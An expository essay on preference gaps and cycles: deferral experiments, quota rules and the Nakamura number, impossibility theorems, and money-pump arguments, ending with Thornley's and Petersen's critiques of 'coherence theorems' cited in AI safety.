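At the end, the researchers drew one menu for each participant and asked for a final choice from it. One participant in four won the chosen headset. Winners who had deferred choosing from that menu paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Winners who had chosen a headset and then switched to a different one paid £4 or £6, so deferring was cheaper than choosing and switching later.

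The researchers checked whether anyone picked x from a menu that included y and then y from a menu that included x, or made a longer cycle of such choices. Of the 128 people who were forced to choose, 57% never did, compared with 71% of the 154 who could decline. The difference is statistically significant.

Most of that difference may come from unanswered menus. Random choices from all 26 menus would almost never be consistent, but random choices from only the menus that the second group answered would be consistent 10% of the time on average. Subtracting these rates leaves 61% for the second group and 57% for the forced group. With fewer than 300 people, chance could easily produce a difference of four points.

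A personality questionnaire gave better evidence for gaps. Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared the third of participants with the highest scores for indecisiveness with the third who had the lowest:

| Share with fully consistent choices | Forced to choose | Free to defer |
|---|---|---|
| Most decisive third | 70% | 72% |
| Most indecisive third | 47% | 78% |

Being forced to choose seems to matter only for indecisive people, as expected if their preferences have more gaps. However, these percentages are not corrected for unanswered menus, and participants filled in the questionnaire after making their choices, so choosing may have influenced how indecisive they felt.

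People who had to choose also became more consistent with practice. The odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu. Some of the gaps in their preferences may have been comparisons they had not yet thought through, rather than lasting conflicts between criteria.

### A direct test for cycles

The headset experiments mostly measured reversals between menus of different sizes. In a supplement to the paper, Costa-Gomes and colleagues report a third experiment that offered only pairs, so every inconsistency was a cycle. They used six lotteries that each had an expected value of €20 but differed in risk. One paid €4 (30% chance), €20 (40%) or €36 (30%). Another paid €1 (10%), €19 (70%) or €33 (20%).

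Of the 100 people who had to choose, 21% produced no cycles, and the figure was not significantly different among the 150 who could defer, at 27%. In the second group, 38% of those who deferred at least once produced no cycles, compared with 20% of those who never deferred. But people chose for themselves whether to defer, and those who did answered fewer questions, so this comparison does not show that deferring made anyone more consistent.

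The cycles that remained are not good evidence for majority rule either. Suppose someone compares two lotteries' lowest, middle and highest prizes and chooses the lottery that is better in more of the three comparisons. Their choices among the six lotteries would contain no cycles. Mistakes could explain many of the observed cycles, because one wrong answer creates a cycle unless the two lotteries are next to each other in the person's ranking. Each pair came up only once, so the experiment cannot distinguish mistakes from stable preferences.

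### Telling a gap from indifference

An indifferent person might decline too, since she doesn't mind which option she gets. *Indifference or Indecisiveness?* (Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok, 2006) shows how choices can distinguish indifference from a gap. In its theory, a chooser may take any option that no other available option beats, so she may take either x or y whether she is indifferent or has a gap. But if she is indifferent, x and y must beat the same options and lose to the same options. So if she may take either x or y, but x beats x-minus and y does not, she has a gap between x and y. The small-improvement test is a special case.

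The headset experiments could not test the theory because participants could name at most one headset per menu. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) let people select several options at once, in both forced and free treatments. Stable preferences that could include indifference, gaps or both explained the choices of nearly 60% of participants well. Those preferences typically included some indifference, which suggests that experiments will overcount gaps if they treat every undecided answer as one.

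*Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (Danan, 2005) starts from the difficulty that someone with complete preferences could have made any choice we observe from a pair. Danan's solution is to let people postpone the choice. In *Are preferences complete?* (Danan and Ziegelmeyer, 2006), people compared a sure gain with a lottery that paid one of two amounts with equal chances. They could commit to one option immediately or wait and choose in a second session, which Costa-Gomes and colleagues say took place a week later.

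Danan and Ziegelmeyer attached a small bonus to committing immediately to either a sure gain or a lottery. An indifferent person should take the bonus, because either option will do. Someone who refuses both the sure gain with the bonus and the lottery with the bonus must want to keep the choice open. They found that preferences were significantly incomplete by this measure, and that this incompleteness had little effect on their conclusions about risk aversion.

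The bonus rules out indifference but not every other reason for waiting. Danan assumes that people strictly prefer to postpone if and only if they have a gap in their preferences. *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* supports the "if" half by showing that someone who leaves her options open whenever in doubt will display a preference for flexibility. The "only if" half is less secure, because someone who prefers the lottery today but expects to learn within the week whether she needs the cash would also give up a small bonus to wait.

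### Choosing a coin toss

In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) offered participants a random choice instead of a delay. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, each question paired a lottery with known chances and a bet with unknown chances, and both paid one of the same two amounts. Participants could choose either or let a random device choose for them.

The amounts were the same throughout, so the lotteries differed only in the chance of winning the larger one. Someone with complete preferences could be indifferent between the bet and at most one of these lotteries, so indifference explains at most one random choice. About half of the participants made more than one.

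This reasoning assumes certainty independence, which implies that if she prefers the lottery to the bet, she values a random mixture of the two less than the lottery and more than the bet. She would then never choose the mixture. People with complete preferences who violate the assumption might choose it, for example because they enjoy randomising. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* also rules out mistakes, distorted probabilities and intransitive indifference (the problem with the thousand cups of coffee) as explanations.

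A second experiment charged a small amount for the random choice. Of the people who chose it more than once, about half were never willing to pay and about a third always were. Cettolin and Riedl interpret this as showing that those who always paid liked randomising, while those who never paid had gaps in their preferences of the kind Bewley described. If the proportions carry over to the first experiment, about a quarter of its participants had such gaps by this measure.

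In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) worked out which choices under uncertainty broad classes of complete preferences can explain, and treated choices outside those limits as evidence of gaps, where people cannot rank the options. Choices that did not fit the standard model, with one utility function and one set of probabilities, usually did not fit the more flexible models of complete preferences either. Halevy and colleagues trace deliberate randomising to indifference, hedging and gaps. Some people may therefore randomise because they cannot rank the options, so a taste for randomising is not always an alternative explanation to a gap.

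### Asking people directly

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 people recruited online to compare pairs of gambles. People could rank either gamble above the other, rank both the same, or say that they didn't know how to rank them. Each gamble paid one amount if a dictionary's word of the day on a future date was a verb and another if it was not. Everyone compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles and, either before or after, answered the same questions when they had to rank one gamble above the other.

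To give people a reason to answer honestly, the researchers used each person's rankings to predict her choice between two other gambles, and gave her the one they predicted she would choose. They left out every question she had answered with "I don't know". People knew little about how the prediction worked, so the incentive relied partly on trust.

39% of participants reported at least one gap, but only about 3% of all comparisons resulted in one. Participants seem to have understood the difference between a gap and indifference. When they compared a reference gamble with itself, 93% reported indifference and less than 1% reported a gap. Gaps also tended to involve gambles whose payments were much further apart, as one would expect if people find large trade-offs hard. If gaps arose because options were too similar to tell apart, the pattern would be the opposite.

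Another check is less informative. If someone couldn't rank a gamble against the reference gamble, she should not prefer the reference to a gamble that paid more in both cases than the one she couldn't rank. Over 80% of the relevant preferences were consistent with this, but the share was similar when people had originally said they were indifferent. The check counts only definite preferences, so it does not show how often people still couldn't rank the better gamble against the reference.

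Transitivity violations fell from 4.0% under forced choice to 1.7% when people could report indifference or gaps in their preferences. Skipped questions can't explain the whole drop, because people still gave a definite preference in over 90% of comparisons. But counting violations that involve indifference raises the 1.7% to 3.3%.

Nielsen and Rigotti attribute a significant proportion of the forced violations to gaps and indifference, because 29% of them involved a pair that the person had elsewhere marked in one of these ways. But 22% of the transitive cases also involved such a pair. These percentages imply that sets with such a pair violated transitivity about 5% of the time, compared with just under 4% for the others. Forced choice seems to cause some violations where people have gaps, but most of the violations in this experiment have another cause.

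They also suggest that up to 98% of people have gaps if we count those who reported a preference but chose the other gamble when forced, which happened in 14% of the cases where people reported a preference. The 98% figure is a weak guide to how common gaps are, because someone with only a 7% chance of making a random mistake on each of more than 40 comparisons would have about a 95% chance of reversing at least one. Stronger evidence is that people reversed their choices most often on the questions where others reported gaps (the correlation is about 0.8). But reversals and reported gaps could both be more common on some questions simply because those questions are harder.

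### Effort and missing information

People may defer because they don't want to think. In the headset experiments, the cost applied only to winners and only at one menu, so each deferral cost less than a penny on average. Eight people deferred at every menu or all but one or two, which looks more like a policy of skipping than a series of hard comparisons. But people were no more likely to defer at larger menus, which take more effort. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, people took 10.5 seconds on average to answer "I don't know" and 8.8 to state a definite preference. The difference isn't quite significant, but it doesn't suggest that people answered "I don't know" to save time.

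Waiting for information explains little of the deferral in the headset experiments. In the first experiment, participants knew they could try on the headsets before their final choice, whereas in the second they learned nothing new. Deferral rates did not differ significantly between the two.

Missing information can also produce gaps. When Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payments from 200 new participants and wrote others as confusing formulas, 76% of the participants reported at least one gap, nearly twice the usual share. So "I don't know" does not always mean that criteria conflict.

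In the main experiment, uncertainty about the chances played only a small part. Among people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported a gap, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When the researchers told new participants the exact probability, 37% still reported a gap. If these people resemble committees, the members disagree mainly about how much risk to take, not about what will happen.

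### Fewer gaps than unanimity predicts

Estimates of how many people have gaps in their preferences depend heavily on the method. Nielsen and Rigotti cite experiments from the 1980s in which about 10% of people were undecided, and a 2015 study in which 87% were unsure at least once when comparing a gamble with a list of rising cash amounts. In the headset experiments, a third of the people who could defer did so at least once.

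These shares are weak evidence of how often a person has a gap. Three independent criteria would disagree on 75% of pairs. Costa-Gomes and colleagues chose headsets that involved trade-offs, yet participants deferred at only about one menu in six. In most of the comparisons in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, one option paid more in one case and less in the other. A committee with one member for each payment would have declined nearly all of them, whereas people declined 3%.

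People therefore seem to combine most attributes into an overall judgement rather than give each one a veto. They lack a preference only when several reasonable ways of combining the attributes disagree. A unanimity committee can still describe this if each member evaluates the whole option and the members usually agree, as in the representation by Dubra and colleagues.

None of these experiments was designed around a rotated profile, where majority and unanimity differ most. Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles have only two payments, so counting which gamble pays more in each case could not produce a cycle. A better test would repeat May's experiment many times with each student and let the students pay a small amount to decline.

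## Quotas between majority and unanimity

In the deferral experiments, people declined to choose far less often than a unanimity committee would, and few people in the earlier experiments showed stable majority cycles. A chooser could also want broad agreement among her criteria without requiring unanimity.

Under a quota rule, a chooser prefers x to y if at least q of her n criteria favour x, where q now stands for the quota rather than a probability. With five criteria and no ties, a quota of 3 is majority rule and a quota of 5 is unanimity. A quota of 4 lets her overrule one dissenting criterion but not two. The quota must be more than half of n, because otherwise she could prefer x to y and y to x at the same time.

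### The Nakamura number

A deciding coalition is a set of criteria whose agreement is enough to give the chooser a preference. Under a quota of 4 out of 5, any four criteria form one. The Nakamura number is the smallest number of deciding coalitions with no criterion common to all of them. If some criterion belongs to every deciding coalition, it has a veto, and the Nakamura number is infinite.

Under a quota rule, a coalition of q of the n criteria leaves out n - q. If k coalitions have no common member, each criterion must be missing from at least one of them, which requires k(n - q) ≥ n. Any such k is enough, because one can divide the criteria into k groups of at most n - q and let each coalition omit a different group. The Nakamura number, the smallest such k, is therefore n/(n - q), rounded up. Freixas and Kurz (2017), in *Bounds for the Nakamura number*, give the example of five members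 and a quota of 3, where 5/2 rounds up to 3. The coalitions {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} share member 3, but adding {1, 2, 4, 5} leaves no member common to all three.

In *The vetoers in a simple game with ordinal preferences* (1979), Nakamura proved a theorem that links this number to cycles. If every criterion is acyclic, the chooser is certain to be acyclic exactly when there are fewer options than the Nakamura number. The proof has two halves, which Kumabe and Mihara (2011), in *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity*, set out in a more general form:

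- Suppose k options form a cycle. Each of the k preferences in it has a deciding coalition behind it. If k is below the Nakamura number, these coalitions share a criterion, and that criterion would have to rank the options in a cycle itself.
- Suppose there are at least as many options as the Nakamura number. Take that many deciding coalitions with no common member, arrange the same number of options in a circle, and assign one coalition to each link. Every criterion is missing from some coalition, so it can break the circle at that link and rank the options in order from there. Each criterion is then transitive, but the chooser has a cycle.

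Ferejohn and Grether (1974), in *On a class of rational social decision procedures*, had already found the condition for quota rules. With m options, cycles are impossible if and only if

q > n(m - 1)/m

The two results agree. Since m is a whole number, it is below the rounded-up value of n/(n - q) exactly when m < n/(n - q). Multiplying both sides by n - q gives m(n - q) < n, which rearranges to Ferejohn and Grether's condition.

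Three options therefore require a quota of more than two thirds, four options more than three quarters, and ten options more than nine tenths. Twelve options require more than eleven twelfths, so Bar-Hillel and Margalit's rule, which requires eleven criteria out of twelve, can still produce a cycle. Majority rule is safer than usual when there are four criteria and no ties. A majority is then three votes, which is more than two thirds of four, so three options cannot form a cycle.

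These results count votes as a share of all the criteria. Heitzig's *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences* also considers quotas that count only the criteria with a preference between the two options. The two kinds of quota give different results for Schumm's boxes of ornaments, where each comparison has one colour in favour, none against and two tied. The colour in favour is 100% of those with a preference, so the boxes form a cycle however high the second kind of quota is. But it is only a third of all the colours, so a quota of two colours out of three leaves every pair undecided.

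### What a higher quota costs

The table shows how many options each quota can handle with five criteria, and how often it gives the chooser a preference. The last three columns use the copying model, each with the stated probability that a criterion follows the common ranking.

| Quota out of 5 | Nakamura number | Cycles impossible with | Pairs decided, probability 0 | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.8 |
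|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | up to 2 options | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 5 | up to 4 options | 37.5% | 65% | 92% |
| 5 | infinite | any number | 6.25% | 24% | 59% |

When the criteria are independent, raising the quota from 3 to 4 leaves the chooser without a preference on most pairs. More criteria make this worse, since random votes tend to split almost evenly. With 100 independent criteria, a quota of 67 rules out cycles among three options but decides only about one pair in a thousand. If each criterion follows the common ranking half the time and is random otherwise, the same quota decides about 97% of pairs.

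High quotas therefore leave few pairs of options unranked when the criteria mostly agree, but majority rule also seldom produces cycles in that case. The case for a quota of 4 is strongest when the chooser compares only a few options and wants a guarantee against cycles for every possible set of rankings.

### Acyclic but not transitive

Suppose five criteria rank five options abcde, bcdea, cdeab, deabc and eabcd. Four of the five rankings, all except bcdea, put a above b. Four also put b above c, four put c above d, four put d above e, and four put e above a. So a chooser with a quota of 4 has a five-option cycle.

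With five criteria, five options and a quota of four, a cycle occurs only when the criteria's rankings are the five rotations of a single ordering, each appearing once. A cycle of five preferences needs at least 20 votes, and a transitive ranking can support at most four of the five preferences. Every criterion must therefore support exactly four, and each must leave out a different one. If all rankings are equally likely, this happens in one profile out of 8.64 million.

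Failures of transitivity are much more common than cycles. If the chooser removes e from the list, the rankings become abcd, bcda, cdab, dabc and abcd. She still prefers a to b, b to c and c to d, each by four votes to one. There is no cycle, because d beats a by only three to two, which is below the quota of four. But her preferences are not transitive, because she prefers a to b and b to c but has no preference between a and c, where a leads by only three to two.

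With five independent criteria and a quota of 4, a chooser who prefers one option to a second and the second to a third has no preference between the first and the third in 20 of 106 cases (19%).

Acyclicity is still enough for choosing from a finite menu. Kumabe and Mihara note that preferences are acyclic exactly when every finite menu contains an option to which the chooser prefers no other option on it. They also prove that at least one option passes a stricter test whenever the number of options is below the Nakamura number. This test rejects an option if every criterion in some deciding coalition ranks another option above it, even if that other option differs between criteria.

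With five criteria and a quota of 4, an option survives if at least two criteria rank it first, because at most three can then rank another option above it. If there are only four options, at least two criteria must rank the same option first, so at least one option survives. With five options, each criterion can rank a different option first, and in the rotated rankings no option survives.

### Options that vary continuously

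Many choices have infinitely many options, such as how to divide a budget or how long to spend on each of several tasks. Nakamura's theorem then guarantees nothing unless some criterion has a veto. But some rankings of such options make little sense, since someone who likes spending two or four hours on a task will probably not hate spending three.

Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, built this into his assumptions. The options form a closed and bounded set without holes or dents, in m dimensions, and preferences are continuous and convex. (Convexity means that a mixture of two options is never worse than the worse of the two.) He proved that an unbeaten option exists for every such profile if and only if

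q > nm/(m + 1)

Guaranteeing an unbeaten option in m dimensions requires the same quota as guaranteeing one among m + 1 separate options. In one dimension, a simple majority is enough, as Black's result on single-peaked rankings would suggest. Two dimensions require more than two thirds, and nine require more than 90%. The guarantee does not rule out cycles, since other options can form a cycle among themselves even when an unbeaten option exists.

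Dividing a fixed total shows why the quota has to rise. Suppose someone splits her free hours between exercise, reading and friends, and judges each plan by three criteria, one for the time given to each activity. For any plan, another that takes an hour from one activity and gives half an hour to each of the others wins by two votes to one. The plans have two dimensions, because the first two shares determine the third. Greenberg's condition therefore requires more than two votes out of three, which means unanimity. Crès and Tvede (2025), in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences*, give the same example with people dividing a cake.

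Lower quotas can work if the voters' preferences are similar enough. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, showed that a 64% majority eliminates all cycles under two assumptions, however many dimensions there are. Crès and Tvede describe the assumptions as follows:

- Preferences are "intermediate". If two voters both prefer x to y, so does anyone whose characteristics lie between theirs. This holds, for instance, if everyone prefers the option closer to her own ideal.
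- The voters' characteristics have a distribution from a broad class of concave ones. An electorate spread evenly over a disc qualifies, but one split into two distant camps does not.

*Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no option can win 64% of the vote against the mean voter's favourite. For any rival option, a flat cut separates the voters who prefer it from the mean voter. Under the paper's concavity assumption, the mean voter's side contains at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the voters, so the rival's share cannot exceed about 63%. For voters spread evenly over a triangle, it cannot exceed 5/9, or about 56%.

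This result is much less useful for a chooser with a few criteria than for a large electorate. Three criteria with ideals at the corners of a triangle do not form a smooth distribution. Any option loses to some other option by two votes to one, or 67%, which meets the 64% quota.

Crès and Tvede's own result uses simple majority rule but allows voters to have incomplete preferences. If each voter supports a change only when it brings the outcome at least 30% closer to her ideal, an unbeaten option always exists, in any number of dimensions. For one person who compares options by a majority of criteria, this implies that the comparison can be more stable when the criteria ignore modest improvements. In a lexicographic semiorder, however, ignoring small differences helps to create cycles.

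### What the impossibility theorems require

Several theorems limit what any rule can achieve, including rules that, unlike quota rules, do not treat all criteria alike. They all assume at least three options, a finite number of criteria, and Arrow's conditions on the rule: it accepts every possible set of transitive rankings, respects unanimity (the weak Pareto principle), and compares two options only by how the criteria rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

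Arrow, in 1951, also required the chooser's preferences to be complete and transitive. Allan Gibbard, in 1969, required only strict preference to be transitive and let indifference fail, as it does with the thousand cups of coffee. John Weymark, in 1984, kept full transitivity but allowed gaps. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, required only acyclicity. The weaker the requirement, the less power the rule has to concentrate:

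| The chooser's preferences must be | The rule must then have |
|---|---|
| Complete and transitive | A dictator, whose strict preferences the chooser always shares |
| Complete, with transitive strict preference | An oligarchy, whose members decide together and each have a veto |
| Transitive, with gaps allowed | An oligarchy |
| Acyclic, with more options than criteria | A criterion with a veto over at least some pairs |

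The oligarchy follows from the overlap between deciding coalitions. Suppose research and teaching together can decide any comparison, and so can research and impact. Let research rank the universities xzy, teaching yxz and impact zyx. Research and teaching put x above z, and research and impact put z above y. If strict preference is transitive, the chooser must prefer x to y, although only research does. By independence, research must then prevail whenever the criteria rank x and y this way, wherever they place z.

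*Power Structure and Cardinality Restrictions for Paretian Social Choice Rules* (Packel, 1980) generalizes this argument to show that the overlap of two deciding coalitions is also deciding. Repeating this step leads to a single smallest deciding coalition, the oligarchy. Each of its members belongs to every deciding coalition and therefore has a veto. If no criterion has special status, the oligarchy must contain all of them, which makes the rule unanimity. No quota below n can therefore guarantee transitivity with three or more options.

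If the chooser's preferences are complete and transitive, the oligarchy can have only one member, who is a dictator. Suppose instead that it has two. One ranks x above x-minus and x-minus above y, and the other ranks y above x and x above x-minus. They disagree about how y compares with x and with x-minus, so completeness requires the chooser to be indifferent in both comparisons. Transitivity would then make her indifferent between x and x-minus, but she prefers x because both members do.

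The example has the same structure as the choice between law and philosophy. The undecided pairs count as intransitive indifference in Gibbard's theorem and as gaps in the preference ordering in Weymark's. The oligarchy is the same in both.

If preferences need only be acyclic, a rule can decide more pairs than unanimity does. Suppose the chooser prefers x to y if research and at least one other criterion favour x. Every preference then agrees with the research ranking, so no cycle is possible with any number of options. In the rotated profile, she prefers x to y (research and impact) and y to z (research and teaching), but has no preference between x and z, because research favours x while teaching and impact favour z. With independent criteria, this rule decides 75% of pairs, compared with 25% for unanimity.

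If the same coalitions decide every pair, some veto of this kind is unavoidable once there are at least as many options as criteria. When none of the n criteria has a veto, each is missing from some deciding coalition, so some set of at most n deciding coalitions has no common member, and the Nakamura number is at most n. Blair and Pollak's theorem also covers rules that give criteria different powers over different pairs. Under such rules, one criterion must still be able to veto a minimum share of the pairs, and that minimum approaches 100% as the number of options grows.

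The same limit applies when a rule chooses from the whole menu at once. Packel considers rules that select one or more options, and calls a coalition "preventing" if it can exclude any option by agreeing that another is better. If every coalition of q criteria is preventing, the menu can contain at most (n - 1)/(n - q) options, rounded down, which is one less than the Nakamura number.

### Using more than the rankings

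The theorems apply to rules that receive only rankings. Heitzig explicitly leaves out degrees of preference for simplicity, while conceding there are good arguments for including them.

The premise excludes adding scores. In the earlier example, the universities x, y and z had totals of 17, 21 and 15. Now raise x's research mark from 8 to 10 and cut y's teaching mark from 9 to 6. The rankings on all three criteria stay the same, but the totals become 19, 18 and 15, and x overtakes y. A rule that uses only rankings must give the same answer in both cases, whereas the sum can change with the scores. Ordering by the sum is always complete and transitive, and it requires no dictator or veto. It still compares x and y without using z's scores, so it keeps the spirit of independence while using more information about each pair.

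Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring strength of preference on each criterion does not avoid Arrow's conclusion unless the units are comparable across criteria.

Someone who has only rankings can still use the sizes of the majorities. Suppose nine criteria favour x over y by 7 to 2, y over z by 6 to 3, and z over x by 5 to 4. Majority rule gives a cycle, but a quota of 6 removes the preference for z over x and leaves x unbeaten. Heitzig proves that every finite menu contains an option that one can defend at every quota above half, in the sense that if a chain of majorities, each meeting the quota, leads from a rival to that option, another such chain leads back.

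Here x is the only such option, so the chooser picks x from the full menu. She picks z when offered only x and z, because five of the nine criteria favour it. The method always gives her something to choose, but her choices from different menus do not fit a single ranking.

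## Whether cycles and gaps can be exploited

Preferences that fit no single ranking may not harm the chooser. The usual argument that cycles are harmful is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to her, that leaves her worse off.

In an example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a university dean in 1955 has three contracts on his desk. Contract x is a full professorship at $5,000, y an associate professorship at $5,500, and z an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers x to y and y to z because of the higher rank, but she prefers z to x because it pays a lot more. (A lexicographic semiorder that looks at pay first and ignores differences of $500 would produce this cycle.) She already has x, and the dean charges $20 for each exchange:

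1. She pays to exchange x for z.
2. She pays to exchange z for y.
3. She pays to exchange y for x.

She now has her first contract again and $60 less, and the dean can start over.

The pump works only if she prefers each new contract by enough to pay for it. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one option to another would give up at least some small amount to get it. A majority committee may not meet this assumption. If money is one more criterion with one vote, then in the rotated profile teaching and impact favour exchanging x for z, but research and money favour keeping x, so the vote is tied and she won't pay. With five criteria that rank five options in rotation, four criteria support every preference in the cycle and one opposes it. A fee only changes the vote to four against two, and majority rule ignores the size of a difference, so she'll pay any fee she can afford.

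### Choosers who look ahead

The candidate loses money because she considers each exchange on its own. Suppose instead that she knows all three offers in advance. Suppose also that only the last one has a fee, so that accepting it would leave her with x-minus, which is x and slightly less money. She can use backward induction, which means predicting her last choice first and working back from it:

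- At the third offer, she would exchange y for x-minus.
- Accepting the second offer therefore leads to x-minus, while refusing it leaves her with z. She prefers z, so she would refuse.
- Accepting the first offer therefore gets her z instead of x, so she accepts.

She ends up with z, which she prefers to x, and pays nothing.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that foresight doesn't protect her if the dean repeats any offer she refuses, up to three offers in total. If she refuses the second offer, the dean repeats it as the third, and she accepts it and ends up with y. If she accepts the second offer the first time, she ends up with x-minus, which she prefers to y. Refusing the first offer would also leave her with y, so she accepts all three offers and pays the fee.

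This reasoning requires her to trust herself to choose rationally even after an irrational refusal. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz discussed a simpler pump in 2020, which avoids the problem because accepting any offer ends the dealings:

1. Pay a small fee and keep x.
2. Exchange x for y.
3. Exchange x for z.

She could refuse all three offers and keep x for free. But she knows she would accept the third offer, because she prefers z to x. So she would accept the second, because she prefers y to z. At the first offer, she is in effect choosing between x-minus and y, so she pays the fee. If adding a penny to every option would leave her preferences unchanged, the dean can add more rounds and charge her over a million dollars.

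She could protect herself by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that she would then have to turn down z at the third offer, although she prefers it to x. If she changes her preferences to match the plan, she is safe only because her preferences are no longer cyclic. She might also dislike x-minus more because she could have had x for free, but Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about that once the chance has gone.

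Gustafsson does not claim that cyclic preferences are likely to cost anyone money in practice. For that to happen, the dean has to know her preference cycle and control the order of the offers, and she has to keep dealing with him.

### The same trades across a gap

Now suppose that she prefers x to x-minus but has a gap between y and each of them. A dealer offers to swap her x for y, and then her y for x-minus. She has no preference between the options in either trade, so she might accept both and end up with x-minus when she could have kept x. Elliott Thornley traces this money pump to Ruth Chang in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023).

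However, she can refuse either trade without acting against her preferences. If she refuses only the second, she has only traded x for y.

The danger depends on how she chooses when she has no preference. If she tosses a coin at each offer, she accepts both offers a quarter of the time. But if the dealer can repeat the second offer, she has a 99.9% chance of accepting it within ten tries. A chooser with gaps in her preferences therefore needs some policy for dealing with them.

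An agent's simplest policy is to refuse any trade across a gap, which is the inertia that Bewley and Wentworth assumed. She then accepts only improvements, so if her preferences are transitive, she never ends up with something worse than what she started with. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, Mandler (2004) uses incomplete preferences to explain why people tend to keep what they have. Behavioural economists more often assume that people's preferences change with what they own. Mandler objects that this assumption makes it impossible to judge whether a decision leaves someone better or worse off.

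The choices of someone who follows this policy can still look cyclic. If she owns y, she won't trade it for x. If she owns x-minus, she won't trade it for y, but she will trade it for x. An observer who took each choice for a preference would see a cycle, but a dealer couldn't exploit it because she refuses two of the three trades. Mandler's *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005) examines the idea that incomplete preferences can make intransitive choices rational.

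If she refuses every trade across a gap, she also misses some improvements. When she owns x-minus and can get x only by accepting y first, she keeps x-minus. Thornley proposes a less restrictive policy, under which she never chooses anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She can then exchange x-minus for y and then y for x, but if she has given up x for y, she refuses x-minus.

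Thornley argues that this policy never makes her act against her preferences if they are transitive, she knows the offers in advance, and she uses backward induction. Suppose she turns down a in order to choose between b and c later. She does this only if at least one of them is not worse than a. The policy could force her to act against a preference only if it excluded the option she preferred, say b, and it would exclude b only if b were worse than a. Since she prefers b to c, c would then also be worse than a by transitivity, and she would not have turned a down.

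The policy protects a cyclic chooser only if she acts against one of her preferences. In the dean's last pump, she turns down y at the second offer. Because she prefers y to z, the policy would then require her to refuse z at the third offer and keep contract x, even though she prefers z to x.

### Can a dealer force a chooser with gaps to pay?

Gustafsson describes a pump that forces such a chooser to pay if she ignores what she has already turned down. She starts with x, and accepting any offer ends the dealings:

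1. Pay a small fee and keep x.
2. Pay a larger fee and keep x.
3. Exchange x for y.
4. Exchange x for y-minus, a slightly worse version of y.

At the fourth offer, she has a gap between x and y-minus, so she might take y-minus. To avoid that risk, she would take y at the third offer. At the second offer, she has a gap between y and x with the larger fee, so she might pay that fee. To avoid that risk, she pays the smaller fee immediately.

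Thornley's policy blocks this pump. An agent who follows it won't take y-minus after refusing y, so refusing y carries no risk. She won't pay the larger fee after refusing the smaller one. She therefore has no reason to pay at all.

Gustafsson accepts that this pump would fail if rationality required people to follow a plan whenever they don't prefer to abandon it. But he sees nothing irrational about taking y-minus at the fourth offer, since y is no longer available and the earlier decision to refuse it has no bearing on the choice. This is a reasonable objection to making the policy a requirement of rationality, but it doesn't show that a chooser with gaps will lose money. She can follow the policy as a habit without ever acting against a preference.

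People may have habits of this kind. *Choices without preferences* (2025) examines how a rational person with incomplete preferences would choose, and applies the analysis to several supposed anomalies, including the sunk cost effect and people's tendency to value things more once they own them.

### Coherence theorems

Thornley wrote to correct a claim that had circulated in AI safety for about fifteen years. According to this claim, "coherence theorems" prove that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another in some respect it cares about and better in none. Thornley examined the theorems that people cite and found that none of them proves this:

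- The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey give conditions under which utilities can represent preferences. They do not mention dominated strategies.
- Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but the losses come from inconsistent beliefs, not from preferences.
- The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes from the start that preferences are complete and transitive.

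Money-pump arguments depend on assumptions about how an agent chooses over time, including the assumption that an agent with gaps in its preferences won't follow a policy like Thornley's. Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so they are much weaker if the pump against gaps fails. His pumps against cycles do not depend on completeness.

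### Petersen's result

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves a more general version of Thornley's point. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit this. An agent that always refuses to trade across a gap can fail this stricter standard.

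Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. At each step, the chooser finds the plans that are still available and acceptable to her, and takes any that was not worse than another plan at an earlier step. Suppose she has given up x for y and can now exchange y for x-minus. Both y and x-minus would be acceptable if she were choosing for the first time. But the plan that ends with x-minus was worse than keeping x, so she keeps y.

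The results assume that no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference, which is always true of transitive preferences. If the chooser knows all the offers, the rule leads her only to outcomes that were acceptable at the start, even if she replans at every step. The same holds under uncertainty if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what she plans to do after it. This condition isn't necessary if she uses a form of backward induction.

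Petersen also considers whether a chooser who follows the rule will gradually come to act as if her preferences were complete, which he calls trammelling. He argues that this does not happen if she knows what offers may come, but that some of her choices may become fixed if unforeseen options appear. Suppose her preferences divide the options into classes, with no gaps within a class and a gap between any two options from different classes. Petersen proves that at least one option from each class remains open to her even then.

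Unanimity committees often don't have preferences that divide the options into classes. In Wentworth's first pizza example, the agent prefers both pepperoni and mushroom to cheese but has a preference gap between pepperoni and mushroom, so the pizzas don't divide into classes and this limit does not apply.

### The contract argument

In 2019, Wentworth argued that gaps need not cost a committee anything. He withdrew this claim in *Why Not Subagents* (2023), written with David Lorell, after Nate Soares had convinced him that such committees miss gains their members could share. Wentworth and Lorell imagine choosing a pizza together, with these utilities:

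| Topping | John Wentworth | David Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

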